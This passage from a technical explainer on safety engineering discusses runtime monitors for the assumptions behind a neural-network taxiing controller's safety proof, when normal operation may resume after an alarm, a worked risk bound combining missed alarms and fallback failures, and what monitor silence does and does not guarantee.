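### When normal operation may resume

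When the surface dries and the alarm stops, the original proof does not automatically apply again, because it also assumes that the aircraft starts within 3 m of the centreline. During the violation, the aircraft may have drifted 7 m from the centreline, where engineers may never have tested the network.

It is safest to treat resumption as the start of a new run and check all the proof's assumptions again. The aircraft needs to verify its position without the camera. With a satellite receiver accurate to 1 m, a reading of at most 2 m from the line confirms that the aircraft is within 3 m of it. The aircraft also needs a full delay budget again, since another violation could begin on the next frame. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) points out that a system cannot determine which violation was the last.

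In Desai and colleagues' framework, the system can return to normal operation only once it is in the safer set. Their third condition ensures that it does not then have to switch straight back to the safe controller. A further condition, which the safety theorem does not need, requires the safe controller to bring the system into the safer set eventually and keep it there for at least Δ. Without this further condition, the system could remain safe but never return to normal operation. An aircraft that brakes to a stop 7 m from the line has this problem, because it needs some other way to get back within 3 m.

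Sinha and colleagues' method does not let the system return to normal operation after an alarm. This is inconvenient after a false alarm but sensible when nobody knows the cause. If the camera has come loose, for example, its estimates may look normal again until the next bump.

### A bound on the overall risk

If the proofs are correct and include every relevant assumption, an unsafe outcome can happen in only two ways. Either a violation occurs and the alarm is missing or too late, or the fallback takes over in time and fails. Let λ be the number of violations per hour, m the share of them with a missing or late alarm, f the number of false alarms per hour, and q the probability that the fallback fails when activated. The rate of unsafe outcomes is then at most

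λm + (λ + f)q.

Here λ + f is an upper limit on how often the fallback takes over, even if the failures are related, because adding the two terms cannot underestimate the total. Jaradat and Punnekkat similarly add the probabilities of different combinations of component failures.

Suppose there are 0.001 violations an hour, 7% of alarms are missing or late, there are 0.01 false alarms an hour, and the fallback fails 0.1% of the time:

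- Missing or late alarms: 0.001 × 0.07 = 0.00007 an hour
- Failed fallbacks: (0.001 + 0.01) × 0.001 = 0.000011 an hour

The total is about 8 unsafe outcomes per 100,000 hours, or one in about 12,000 hours. Without a monitor, the proof would allow an unsafe outcome for every violation, or one in 1,000 hours.

The formula includes the risk from unnecessary stops caused by false alarms, so a stricter threshold can make the bound worse. Suppose a stricter threshold halves the share of missing and late alarms to 3.5% but raises false alarms tenfold, to 0.1 an hour. The first term falls to 0.000035, but the second rises to 0.000101, which raises the bound to about 14 in 100,000.

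A single value of q can also hide the ice problem. Fallback tests on dry tarmac might give a failure rate of 0.1%, while 20% of the stops caused by real violations fail because the surface is slippery. Missing and late alarms then contribute 0.00007, timely alarms about real violations contribute 0.00093 × 0.2 = 0.000186, and false alarms contribute 0.00001. The total is about 27 in 100,000, more than three times the first estimate. Engineers therefore need to measure fallback failures during violations as well as in normal conditions.

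The value of m was measured on staged violations and applies only to violations like those. Assumptions that nobody wrote down need an extra term. If they fail 0.0001 times an hour and no monitor reacts, they can add as much as 10 in 100,000, which is more than the original total.

### What silence proves

The absence of an alarm is stronger evidence for some assumptions than for others. If an accurate speed sensor has never triggered its monitor, the speed was within the limit at every measurement. The rain sensor is only a proxy for surface wetness, so no alarm from its monitor only makes a dry surface likely.

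The absence of an alarm also guarantees less about the present than about the past. Suppose the monitors detect every violation of the taxiing proof's assumptions within 4 s. If they are silent now, no violation began more than 4 s ago, so the aircraft was within 5 m of the line 4 s ago. It may have drifted since then, so the only guarantee for the present is that it is within 9 m of the line and can stop safely if the surface is still dry.

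Real monitors miss some violations, so this conclusion is probabilistic. With the rates above, the chance that a violation occurred during an hour without an alarm is about 7 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 if there were no monitor. The lower figure applies only while the monitors are working. A monitor that has lost power also raises no alarm, so each monitor should send a regular signal whose absence triggers the fallback.
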